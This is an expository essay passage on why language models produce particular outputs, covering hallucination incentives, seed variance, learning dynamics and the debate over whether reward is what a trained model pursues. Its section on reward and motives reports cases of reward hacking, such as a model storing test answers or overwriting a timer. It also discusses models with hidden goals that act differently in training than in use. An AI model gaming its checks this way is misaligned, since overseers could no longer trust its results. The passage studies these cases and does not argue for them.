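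One proposal is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used 4,326 factual questions and a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Every model gave fewer wrong answers with this method, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the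 question stated how wrong answers and abstentions would be scored, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without the method, all four had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The experiment shows that ordinary accuracy scores discourage developers from using a method that reduces hallucination. To find out whether such scores cause models to guess, someone would have to develop similar models under different scoring rules and compare them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark results. If so, benchmarks shape a model even when no training stage uses them as its objective.

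*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports experiments meant to complement the 2025 analysis. A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded it for answering. The 2025 analysis describes both causes but doesn't separate them empirically, and Vempala, who co-wrote it, calls it "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. To try to separate the causes, the 2026 study compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model should be about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply would be different for each.

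*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) responds directly to Kalai and colleagues and denies that incentives are the problem. It argues that they mistake the probability of a token for confidence, and that transformers hallucinate because their architecture can't represent knowledge at all. These objections don't seem to apply to Kalai and colleagues' theorem about pretraining, which uses only probabilities and doesn't assume that the model knows anything.

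The objection is stronger against the argument about guessing, because a model can abstain at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity helps predict whether their answers are correct. The two-answer method also partly separated good answers from bad ones.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, a fact was anything the document distribution could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version fixes this by defining valid texts separately, but it still assumes that all the training text is valid.

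### "Sydney" again

The singleton theorem gives no reason to expect a model to name "Sydney" as Australia's capital. Kalai and colleagues note that language models rarely hallucinate about national capitals, because the training text repeats them many times.

The paper's broader theorem allows for other sources of error, such as a model that is too limited to capture a pattern. The paper's example is an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Such a model has to treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" identically, since both end in "out of". If "her mind" is the only right ending for one and "his mind" for the other, the model must be wrong at least half the time, whatever its training. A modern model can read the whole question about Australia, so a limit this simple can't explain the answer "Sydney". False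 statements in real training text might explain it, but the theorem assumes there are none.

The argument of McCoy and colleagues is more useful here, because it gives a reason for the bias towards common words that Michaelov and colleagues measured. It implies that a model unsure of the answer should err towards "Sydney" rather than "Hobart". The same reasoning would cover Istanbul and Toronto, and it implies that France should be easy, because its capital is also the city people mention most. The argument could therefore explain why the model tends to name the largest city, and why this particular error went in that direction. But it would apply equally to a model that gives "Sydney" a slightly raised probability and still answers "Canberra".

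### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that, at least for now, we understand a network best through its objective, learning rule and architecture, not through its trained weights. A program of fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it classifies an image as a cat except by pointing to those weights.

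They think that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. No comparable set of rules is known for Go. People have written many books of advice about it, but any short list of rules leaves out others that would greatly improve a player's game. A network that plays Go well has to contain something equally complicated.

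Lillicrap and Kording trace this complexity to the world the network learns about. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No short rule generates these facts. A network that handles many subjects needs a great many such facts, so its weights probably can't be compressed into anything a person could read. But the training recipe stays short, and someone who knows it can change it to build a different network.

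The work on ciphers and birthdays partly supports them, because both teams made predictions without looking at any weights. But both teams needed facts about the training text. McCoy and colleagues had to know which sentences and tasks were common, and Kalai and colleagues had to know how many facts appeared only once.

The best objection is that the recipe is short because it leaves out the data, which by Lillicrap and Kording's own argument supplies most of the information. By Lipton's rule, the recipe therefore can't explain why two models trained with the same code on different text give different answers. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that the data can't be communicated in any straightforward way. They are mainly interested in understanding that helps people build and modify networks, and the recipe may be enough for that.

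Explaining one output also doesn't require a compact description of the whole network. A Go commentator can explain why a player defended a group of stones without being able to write down a complete strategy for the game. Lillicrap and Kording accept that simplified descriptions can be useful for simple behaviour such as eye movements, but doubt that any compact description could perform a complex task. An explanation of the output "Sydney" only has to identify what made the difference in that case, which might be a small part of what the network learned. It doesn't have to answer other questions about geography.

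## What the training objective leaves undetermined

Lillicrap and Kording's recipe includes a learning rule and an architecture, but people who explain an output usually mention only the objective. The objective is equally consistent with every output, many models that behave differently can satisfy it, and the trained model may not be optimizing for it.

### An explanation that fits every output

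Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that use facts about a model's training to show that it has no mind. One of their complaints applies to explanation by training objective even when nobody is asking about minds. It goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation of an output should give us some reason to expect that output rather than others.
2. "It was trained to predict the next token" is true of a language model whatever it outputs.
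3. A statement that is equally true whatever happens gives no reason to expect one outcome rather than another.
4. So the statement doesn't explain the output.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which covers everything people do and predicts none of it.

In one test of whether someone can keep track of another person's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. Replying to an objection, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that next-token training does not by itself predict that a model will succeed on this familiar story and fail on slightly altered ones. That prediction depends on a further hypothesis, that the model is matching surface patterns. The training is equally consistent with the model having learned to track beliefs in general.

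Suppose a pattern-matching model would pass 20 per cent of altered stories, and a model with the general ability would pass 90 per cent. Someone who knows only the objective and thinks the two equally likely should expect a pass rate of 55 per cent. If they then search the training text and find thousands of copies of the original story and almost no variants, pattern matching becomes more likely. If its probability rises to 0.8, the expected pass rate falls to 34 per cent, even though the objective has not changed.

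This suggests a reply to the argument. Premise 2 is true of the objective alone, but not of the objective combined with facts about the data. *Embers of autoregression* predicted that models would decode common ciphers better than rare ones, and the experiments could have contradicted that prediction. The objective still matters in such a prediction because it determines which facts about the data are relevant. How often "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is" matters a great deal for a network trained to predict the next token, but hardly at all for one trained to sort documents by language.

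### Many models with the same loss

Even the objective and the data together may not determine the output:

1. The loss depends only on the model's outputs for the examples it scores.
2. Many settings of the weights give nearly the same loss on those examples but different outputs on other inputs.
3. Which of these settings a training run reaches depends partly on chance.
4. So for some inputs, the objective and the data leave the output open.

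Premise 1 follows from the formula for the loss, since a prompt that isn't in the training text adds no term to the average. Two models that differ only in their response to that prompt have the same loss. Training still changes how a model responds to unscored prompts, but the loss doesn't measure whether those changes are good.

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence implies another. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 training pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first, and that the first implies the second in 95 of those 100. One model labels every such pair "implied". Another identifies who did what to whom, and the two perform equally well on all other pairs. The first model gets five more pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. On a test made up entirely of overlapping pairs with no implication, it would score 0 per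 cent and the other model 100.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen found a less extreme version of this in real models. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new pairs from the same source.

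The team then tested the copies on HANS, a test for catching models that rely on shortcuts. Some of its sentence pairs swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Suppose one copy got the doctor and lawyer example wrong and another got it right. Both had the same objective, data, architecture and pretrained weights, so by Lipton's rule none of these explains why only one erred. The copies differed because of their seeds, but we can't tell from a seed's value what a copy learned.

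*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work to *BERTs of a feather*. The copies that did relatively well used syntax, while those that failed treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. The two groups also lie in separate basins (regions of low loss with higher loss between them), so the runs did not simply scatter around one solution.

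But the seed had little effect on most of the copies' behaviour. Performance was reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS. On the MNLI test, two copies agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of labels. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the test's 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526, some of which are arguably mislabelled. For those 7,052 pairs, what the copies had in common is a much better candidate for explaining why they were right or wrong.

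### Different seeds from the start of training

The copies of BERT shared their pretraining, but the models in *PolyPythias* didn't. With few exceptions, models of the same size reached similar accuracy whatever the seed, but they often chose different answers to particular questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_c$ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5 per cent of questions. The largest of these models had only 410 million weights.

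*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models from the same collection gave to every possible next token. Between about 256 and 2,000 updates, models trained from different seeds became less alike, although the loss kept falling. They were starting to use context, apparently each in its own way. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did.

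Fehlauer and colleagues also found that, by the end of training, models trained from different seeds made similar predictions for frequent words and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, their predictions differed more than they had before training, when all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. Explaining an output from the objective and data is therefore likely to work better for "the" than for the name of an obscure town.

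The seed can matter most when a model is only just able to learn something. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of the open-weight Qwen2.5 models with random values. They retrained the models on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model (0.5 billion weights) scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent (the score for guessing) or above. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent or better.

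If half the runs scored 0 and half scored 30, no run would have scored near the average of 15. The objective and the data might then explain why each run had an even chance of learning the format, but not why a particular run learned it. The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of counting correct answers, so they weren't just a product of the scoring. But they disappeared with more questions in the mixture, and a model three times the size didn't show them even at 10 per cent. How much is left to chance therefore depends on the data and the size of the model.

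Recent studies differ on how much the seed matters. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061, and half the gaps were 0.020 or less. But three seeds can easily miss an uncommon result. If one run in ten learned a different rule, a set of three runs would miss it 73 per cent of the time.

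*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a pattern much like that of the BERT copies in language models adapted to transcribe speech. Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. For a model with 8 billion weights, the corresponding figures across three seeds were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

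The objective and the data can still explain what nearly all runs have in common, and how likely a run is to turn out one way or another. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know why models of a certain kind make a mistake, but a user asking about one model's answer may be asking about those details. Training many copies of a large model costs too much, so usually nobody knows whether a particular answer would have been the same with a different seed.

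### What training rewards and what the model pursues

Suppose an assistant praises a bad poem and someone explains that it did so "to get a good rating". This explanation assumes that a model trained on a reward comes to pursue that reward, which is a stronger claim than that training rewarded praise.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's weights, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. That computation may have been about the rubbish rather than the button, so the robot can become very good at earning reward without pursuing it. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward over finishing the task when it could have only one.

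Turner argues that selecting for models that get a lot of reward need not produce models that aim for reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who aim to maximise it. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always goes along with it. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, a model that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal.

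Experiments with a video game called CoinRun show how this can happen. A character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes networks trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested with the coin in random places. In the tests, the character generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

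*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a similar test. After training on 100,000 levels, the network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin in a random place, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may mean only that the trained network had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In the 2021 experiments, though, networks missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so seeing the coin had some effect on their behaviour.

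The network was always rewarded for getting the coin, so the reward can't explain why it learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The training levels affected which of the two it learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin was placed at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level, the network learned to collect it anywhere in a level.

Turner's essay concerns algorithms that make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* records the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One argument for this view is that a network can learn to plan for reward even if its training algorithm does not plan.

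Recent models have made the dispute more pressing because they sometimes earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend. A model asked to write a program may store the answers the tests check for. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that such a model has found an unintended solution to the task, which isn't the same as seeking reward for its own sake. A commenter replies by citing a model that was supposed to speed up a calculation but overwrote the timer instead. This is closer to tampering with the reward itself, but a model seeking high reward and one seeking only a low timer reading could both have done it.

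Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Physics of RL* explores another reason to expect it, which is that training on many different tasks might favour a habit that helps with all of them, such as working out what will earn reward. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* claimed that misbehaviour in current models, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles an effort to do well in training and evaluations.

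That resemblance doesn't show what the model's motive is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that a model could do well in training because it wants reward, has learned habits that suit particular situations, or has an unrelated long-term goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that models with different motives can behave almost identically in training and very differently once people use them. Turner's test, which makes the model choose between reward and a finished task, would be better evidence of its motive than high scores.

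We can say that the assistant praised the poem because training rewarded praise without assuming any of these motives. This means only that earlier rewards made praise more probable, which Turner would accept. We could support it by showing that raters preferred flattering replies and that similar training without this preference produced less flattery. To say that the assistant was trying to get a good rating, we would also need evidence that it would stop praising poems if praise no longer led to good ratings, even without further training.

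In pretraining, the next token comes from a document and stays the same whatever the model predicts. The loss therefore doesn't directly favour choosing words that make the model's later text easier to predict. Someone who knows that the objective is accurate prediction might still suppose that the model chooses words this way, which would be the same confusion.

### Whether training makes "it reasons" unnecessary

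People also argue that a model's training on human text already explains what it writes, so we don't need to say that it reasons or feels. Grzankowski and colleagues say such an argument has to meet two conditions. The training explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

Some people think that a mechanical explanation of an output often doesn't compete with one that gives reasons. A person's remark can be explained in terms of neurons, but few people conclude that the person had no reason for making it. Someone who argues that a model has no reasons because it is "just multiplying matrices" must either apply the same argument to people or explain why it works only for models.

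The training explanation does plausibly compete when a model reports an experience. Suppose a model writes that it feels lonely between conversations. From a person, this would be evidence of loneliness. But the training text contains many descriptions of loneliness, and a network that had learned to continue such text could write one whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that training may explain these reports completely. If so, the reports wouldn't be evidence of experience, but that wouldn't show that the model has none.

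They argue that reasoning is different because learning to reason is one way to get better at predicting human text. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical inference, and human text contains many similar cases. The objective therefore helps explain why a model might have learned to reason, although it doesn't guarantee that the model did.

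The two cases seem to differ in what would improve the predictions. A model that can work from premises will do better on new problems than one that has only memorised old ones. It's much harder to see how feeling lonely would help a model predict what lonely people write.

For familiar problems, though, memorised text can be enough to produce an answer, and then an explanation from training may compete with one from reasoning too. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle is altered so that the mother is the parent who died. Reasoning from the facts in the prompt would have ruled that answer out, so the popularity of the original riddle explains it better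 than reasoning does.

This doesn't show that those models can't reason at all. Many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

The training explanation must also be better than the mental one. Its usual advantage is that it assumes less, but Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is a reason to prefer it only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. "It can track other people's beliefs" predicts that a model will pass new versions of the Sally test, whereas "it predicts the next token" doesn't predict whether the model will pass or fail. This comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a specific mental claim against a very vague claim about training. A vague mental claim such as "it has a mind" also predicts almost nothing, and a specific training claim such as "the training text repeats this riddle with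 this answer" predicts a particular mistake.

Grzankowski and colleagues are more willing to attribute beliefs than experiences to models, because some theories of belief have relatively weak requirements. On one such theory, believing something means having an internal state that represents it and affects behaviour as beliefs do. Training on human text doesn't rule this out. But "it believes that Sydney is the capital" would still be a poor explanation of our example, because the model would probably name Canberra if someone asked again.

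## How training updates produce a tendency

Users usually send text that the model never trained on, so if training made an assistant more likely to praise bad poems, it did so mostly through updates on other poems. An update on one example can change the model's responses to other prompts because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Learning dynamics, the study of how a model's weights and behaviour change from one update to the next, describes how far this effect spreads.

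### One update and two prompts

An invented network has one layer, two weights and two possible answers, Sydney and Canberra. It turns each prompt into a pair of numbers, multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of Sydney against Canberra. "The largest city in Australia is" becomes (1, 0), and "The capital of Australia is" becomes (0.8, 0.6). For this network, the similarity of the two prompts is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6, or 0.8, and the similarity of each prompt to itself is 1. If the weights are −1.386 and −0.462, both prompts have log-odds of −1.386, so Sydney has a probability of 0.2 on each.

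Now the network trains on the true sentence "The largest city in Australia is Sydney", with a step size of 0.5. Sydney had a probability of 0.2 where 1 would have been perfect, so the error is 0.8. The log-odds of Sydney on the other prompt, the one about the capital, change by the product of the step size, the similarity and the error:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

Training on a true sentence about the largest city raises the probability that the network wrongly names Sydney as the capital from 0.2 to about 0.26 (log-odds from −1.386 to −1.066). On the trained prompt, the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.27, only slightly more.

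Suppose the next training sentence is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The network already gives Canberra a probability of 0.74, so the error is 0.26, and the update lowers Sydney's probability on that prompt to 0.23. After one true sentence of each kind, Sydney is still more probable than it was at the start. With enough repetitions the network would get both prompts right, because their pairs differ in the second number, but if the similarity were 1, no number of repetitions would be enough.

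### The same rule in a large network

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down one update on a language model in the same way. Let $x_u$ be the prompt in the training example, $y_u$ the correct next token, and $x_o$ the prompt whose answer we observe. To a close approximation, the log-probabilities of all the tokens at $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

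Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the trained example, which is the probability the model gave each token, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. Backpropagation turns this error into a change in every weight, and each changed weight shifts the logits at $x_o$. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ combines these two steps by multiplying the gradients of the logits at one prompt by those at the other. It is large when the same weights affect the logits at both prompts in the same way. In the one-layer example, $\mathcal{K}$ reduces to the number 0.8.

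The remaining term, $\mathcal{A}$, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from every token's change, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. That amount cancels when we compare two tokens, so the change in the log-odds of Sydney against Canberra depends only on the step size, the similarity and the error.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses a network that reads handwritten digits to show how an update on one image affects the network's response to others. After one update on an image of a 4, the network gave "4" more probability when shown a 9, but its response to a 0 hardly changed. The images most affected by an update need not be the ones a person would judge similar, although here they were.

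For a reply of many tokens, the formula adds up a contribution from every position in the training text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which concerns models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this complication by applying the formula only to the reply's first token. This is reasonable because refusals often begin in a recognisable way. A model that has learned to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" may well start to refuse "How do I kill a frozen program?" if the network treats the two prompts as similar enough.

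### Adding up the updates

A model's final log-odds on a prompt are its initial log-odds plus the changes from all the updates. If training on sentences about Istanbul and Toronto shifts the log-odds on questions about the capitals of Turkey and Canada the way the sentence about Sydney did for Australia, the updates together produce a tendency to name the largest city, even if no single example would produce it alone.

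The sum is hard to calculate because both the similarities and the errors change during training. The formula also leaves out effects that depend on the square of the step size, which Ren grants can matter over a long run. His longer-range explanations assume only that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable, so that an image of a 4 keeps affecting 9s more than 0s. In the digit experiment, the ranking was mostly stable after an unsettled start.

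The errors change more, which can make a prediction reverse direction during training. Ren describes this for a wrongly labelled example, such as a picture of a horse with the label "plane". The prediction first moves towards "horse" because of updates on other pictures of horses. Once the network classifies those pictures well, their errors are close to zero and updates on them barely affect the prediction. Updates on the mislabelled picture itself then move the prediction towards "plane". An explanation of why the network answered "horse" halfway through training would therefore need to mention the other horse pictures, while an explanation of its final answer would need to mention the label.

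Ren and Sutherland looked for similar effects in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 prompts with good replies and tracked the probability of 14 kinds of reply for 500 of those prompts. The training reply became steadily more probable. Rewordings of it became more probable at first and then less probable. This fits the formula, because the shrinking error raises their probability less and less, while every gain for the training reply leaves less probability for everything else. Ungrammatical strings became less probable throughout.

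Good replies to other questions in the training set, however, kept becoming more probable as answers to the wrong question. Ren attributes this to two effects of training. Training on a question with its own correct reply also raises the probability of the misplaced reply, which partly resembles the correct one. Training on the misplaced reply with the question it belongs to has the same effect, which is stronger when the two questions are similar. This may be how some hallucinations arise. In one case Ren discusses, a model writing Python code imports a function called "fscore", which doesn't exist, perhaps because forum posts use that name informally. Ren and Sutherland rightly call the explanation hypothetical, since a misplaced reply can become more probable without the model ever giving it.

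### When training lowers a probability

Preference training such as DPO also makes rejected replies less probable. Ren and Sutherland found that this can have a side effect they call squeezing. Suppose a reply could open with any of four words, and training lowers the probability of the least likely one. The table uses invented probabilities to show the result of one update with a step size of 1.

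| Opening word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

D lost less than one percentage point, but A gained ten, almost all from B and C. The update raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable of them gains most. Ren and Sutherland show that, in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, the rejected token always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. The effect tends to be stronger when the rejected token was already improbable.

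The same DPO update also pushes up the probability of a preferred reply, but if that reply begins with B, squeezing may still lower its probability. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain an earlier finding that running DPO for too long makes even the preferred replies less likely.

One difficulty with this explanation is that, by Ren's own calculation, the squeezing cancels out if the two replies share the same preceding text and the two pushes are equally strong. He replies that the cancellation weakens after the replies diverge. For "I think" and "I don't believe", the preceding text is identical only up to the second word. He accepts that the full explanation has to cover many updates, which the one-step analysis does not.

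Even so, because of squeezing, a user can't safely conclude that raters liked A just because a model nearly always opens with it. In the example, nobody had ever compared A with anything, and it became more common because training penalised D.

### When training rewards the model's own answers

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning. The model now trains on answers it sampled, and each answer's contribution to the update is multiplied by its reward.

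Tomihari splits the similarity between two contexts into two parts. One compares their feature vectors, the lists of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. The other depends on how the earlier layers change. In two models with about 3 billion weights, the cosine similarity between feature vectors averaged 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Even the least similar pairs Tomihari found had a similarity above zero.

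Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, the first part of the similarity raises a rewarded token more than any other token on every prompt. Since the model sampled that token, it was probably already quite likely, and the update makes it more likely.

In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, the probabilities for the first token of the reply became more concentrated with every pass through the data, and the replies became more alike in meaning and style. Training for one pass on high-reward data also left the probabilities more concentrated than training on low-reward data. These results fit the theory, but the proof implies greater concentration only when the reward is positive. In the experiment, answers with below-average rewards had the opposite effect, and the proof doesn't show which effect is stronger.

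If the account is right, rewarding a stock opening on some prompts could be enough to make it common on unrelated prompts where it was never rewarded.

### Leftovers and by-products

These formulas describe how a model changes during training. Researchers more often start with the finished model, find a component that seems to do something sensible, and conclude that the model relies on it. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who co-wrote the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, criticises this habit in *Interpretability Creationism*. She compares it to explaining an animal's body without considering evolution.

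Some components may be leftovers, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models make predictions much as simple counts of word sequences would, and parts that served this early strategy could remain after a better one develops. Other components may be by-products that never helped, and both kinds can look meaningful in a finished model.

Removing a component and checking whether performance drops is a better test, but Saphra thinks it can mislead too. Later parts of the network may have adapted to a leftover component, for instance by cancelling its output, so removing the component can lower performance even though the model no longer needs what it computes. The test can also miss a component's role in training, since a component that the finished model can do without may have been essential for learning something else.

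Saphra concedes that some claims about a model can be established without studying its training. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution, and researchers can likewise establish that a neuron responds to a certain kind of word by studying the finished model. She also grants that causal claims require experiments, not just observations of training.

### Does a language model need syntactic attention?

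*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a well-known structure in BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads, the units that move information between positions, specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "builds", and another might link "nests" to "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure. Earlier researchers had found these heads in fully trained models and shown that removing them harmed the model more than removing other heads.

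If the structure matters for grammar, we might expect models with more of it to have better grammar. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes a comparison of 25 BERT models trained from different seeds. The team measured the structure by how well a model's attention recovered the grammatical links in a sentence. They found no significant correlation or clear pattern between this measure and either the loss or performance on the grammar test BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher score. The result was not decisive, because chance differences between seeds may have been too small to reveal an effect.

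In all three training runs that the team followed, the structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 updates in, while the loss dropped steeply. The grammar scores jumped only after the structure had levelled off. We would expect this order if grammatical ability depended on the structure, but some third change could have produced both.

The team therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that depends on how much attention the model pays to grammatically related words:

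$$L = L_{\text{hidden words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

$D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure by penalising this attention, and a negative $\lambda$ promotes the structure. The table gives averages of three runs after 100,000 updates. The team fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

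| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Promoting it made both jumps come earlier, but the final grammar score was no better than usual, and the loss and the GLUE score were much worse. The structure seems to help with grammar up to a point, but too much of it seems to keep the model from learning other things.

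The results of the brief suppression support this reading. Chen and colleagues think it gave the model time to learn a competing strategy that uses context differently. The models developed the structure sooner after the team lifted the penalty and were slightly better at 100,000 updates, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models suppressed for much longer never showed the jump in structure.

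Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for some grammatical abilities, which the experiments on finished models could not establish. But the suppressed models still scored 0.67 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, so much of their grammar did not depend on the structure. The penalty also discouraged attention to grammatically related words in every head, which may have deprived the model of useful information as well as preventing heads from specialising. Either effect could explain the higher loss.

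Saphra and her co-authors used a similar check on text classifiers that had learned different rules from different seeds. The classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently, but those in the worse cluster might just have been learning more slowly. Checkpoints ruled this out, because models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued.

### Why this output, or why this behaviour?

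Biderman and colleagues prefer to ask how a behaviour developed, and cite the syntactic attention study in support. They accept that "Why did the model do X on input Y?" is a useful question for companies concerned with product assurance or legal compliance, but call it "fundamentally limited" as science. An explanation of one output applies to one set of weights, whereas an answer to "Why did the model develop this behaviour?" can apply to every model the training process produces. Developers could also use that answer to work out when to step in, before an unwanted behaviour becomes established.

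They are right that the second question has more general answers, but one of their examples shows why those answers may not explain a particular output. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to some users' prompts. Suppose a user typed "CEO" and got a picture of a woman because OpenAI had added "female" to the prompt. An accurate account of how the model came to associate chief executives with white men would not explain that picture, and would lead us to expect a white man instead.

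Explaining single cases is also a normal part of science. Accident investigators ask why one aircraft crashed, and geologists ask why one volcano erupted when it did. Their answers rely on both general laws and particular facts, and a case that the accepted laws can't explain may lead to better laws.

Before asking why a model developed a habit of decoding ciphers into probable sentences, researchers have to decide which outputs are instances of that habit. When GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", it may have favoured the more likely sentence, or it may have copied a letter without shifting it. If many of its errors were copying errors, an account of how the model learned to favour likely sentences would not explain them.

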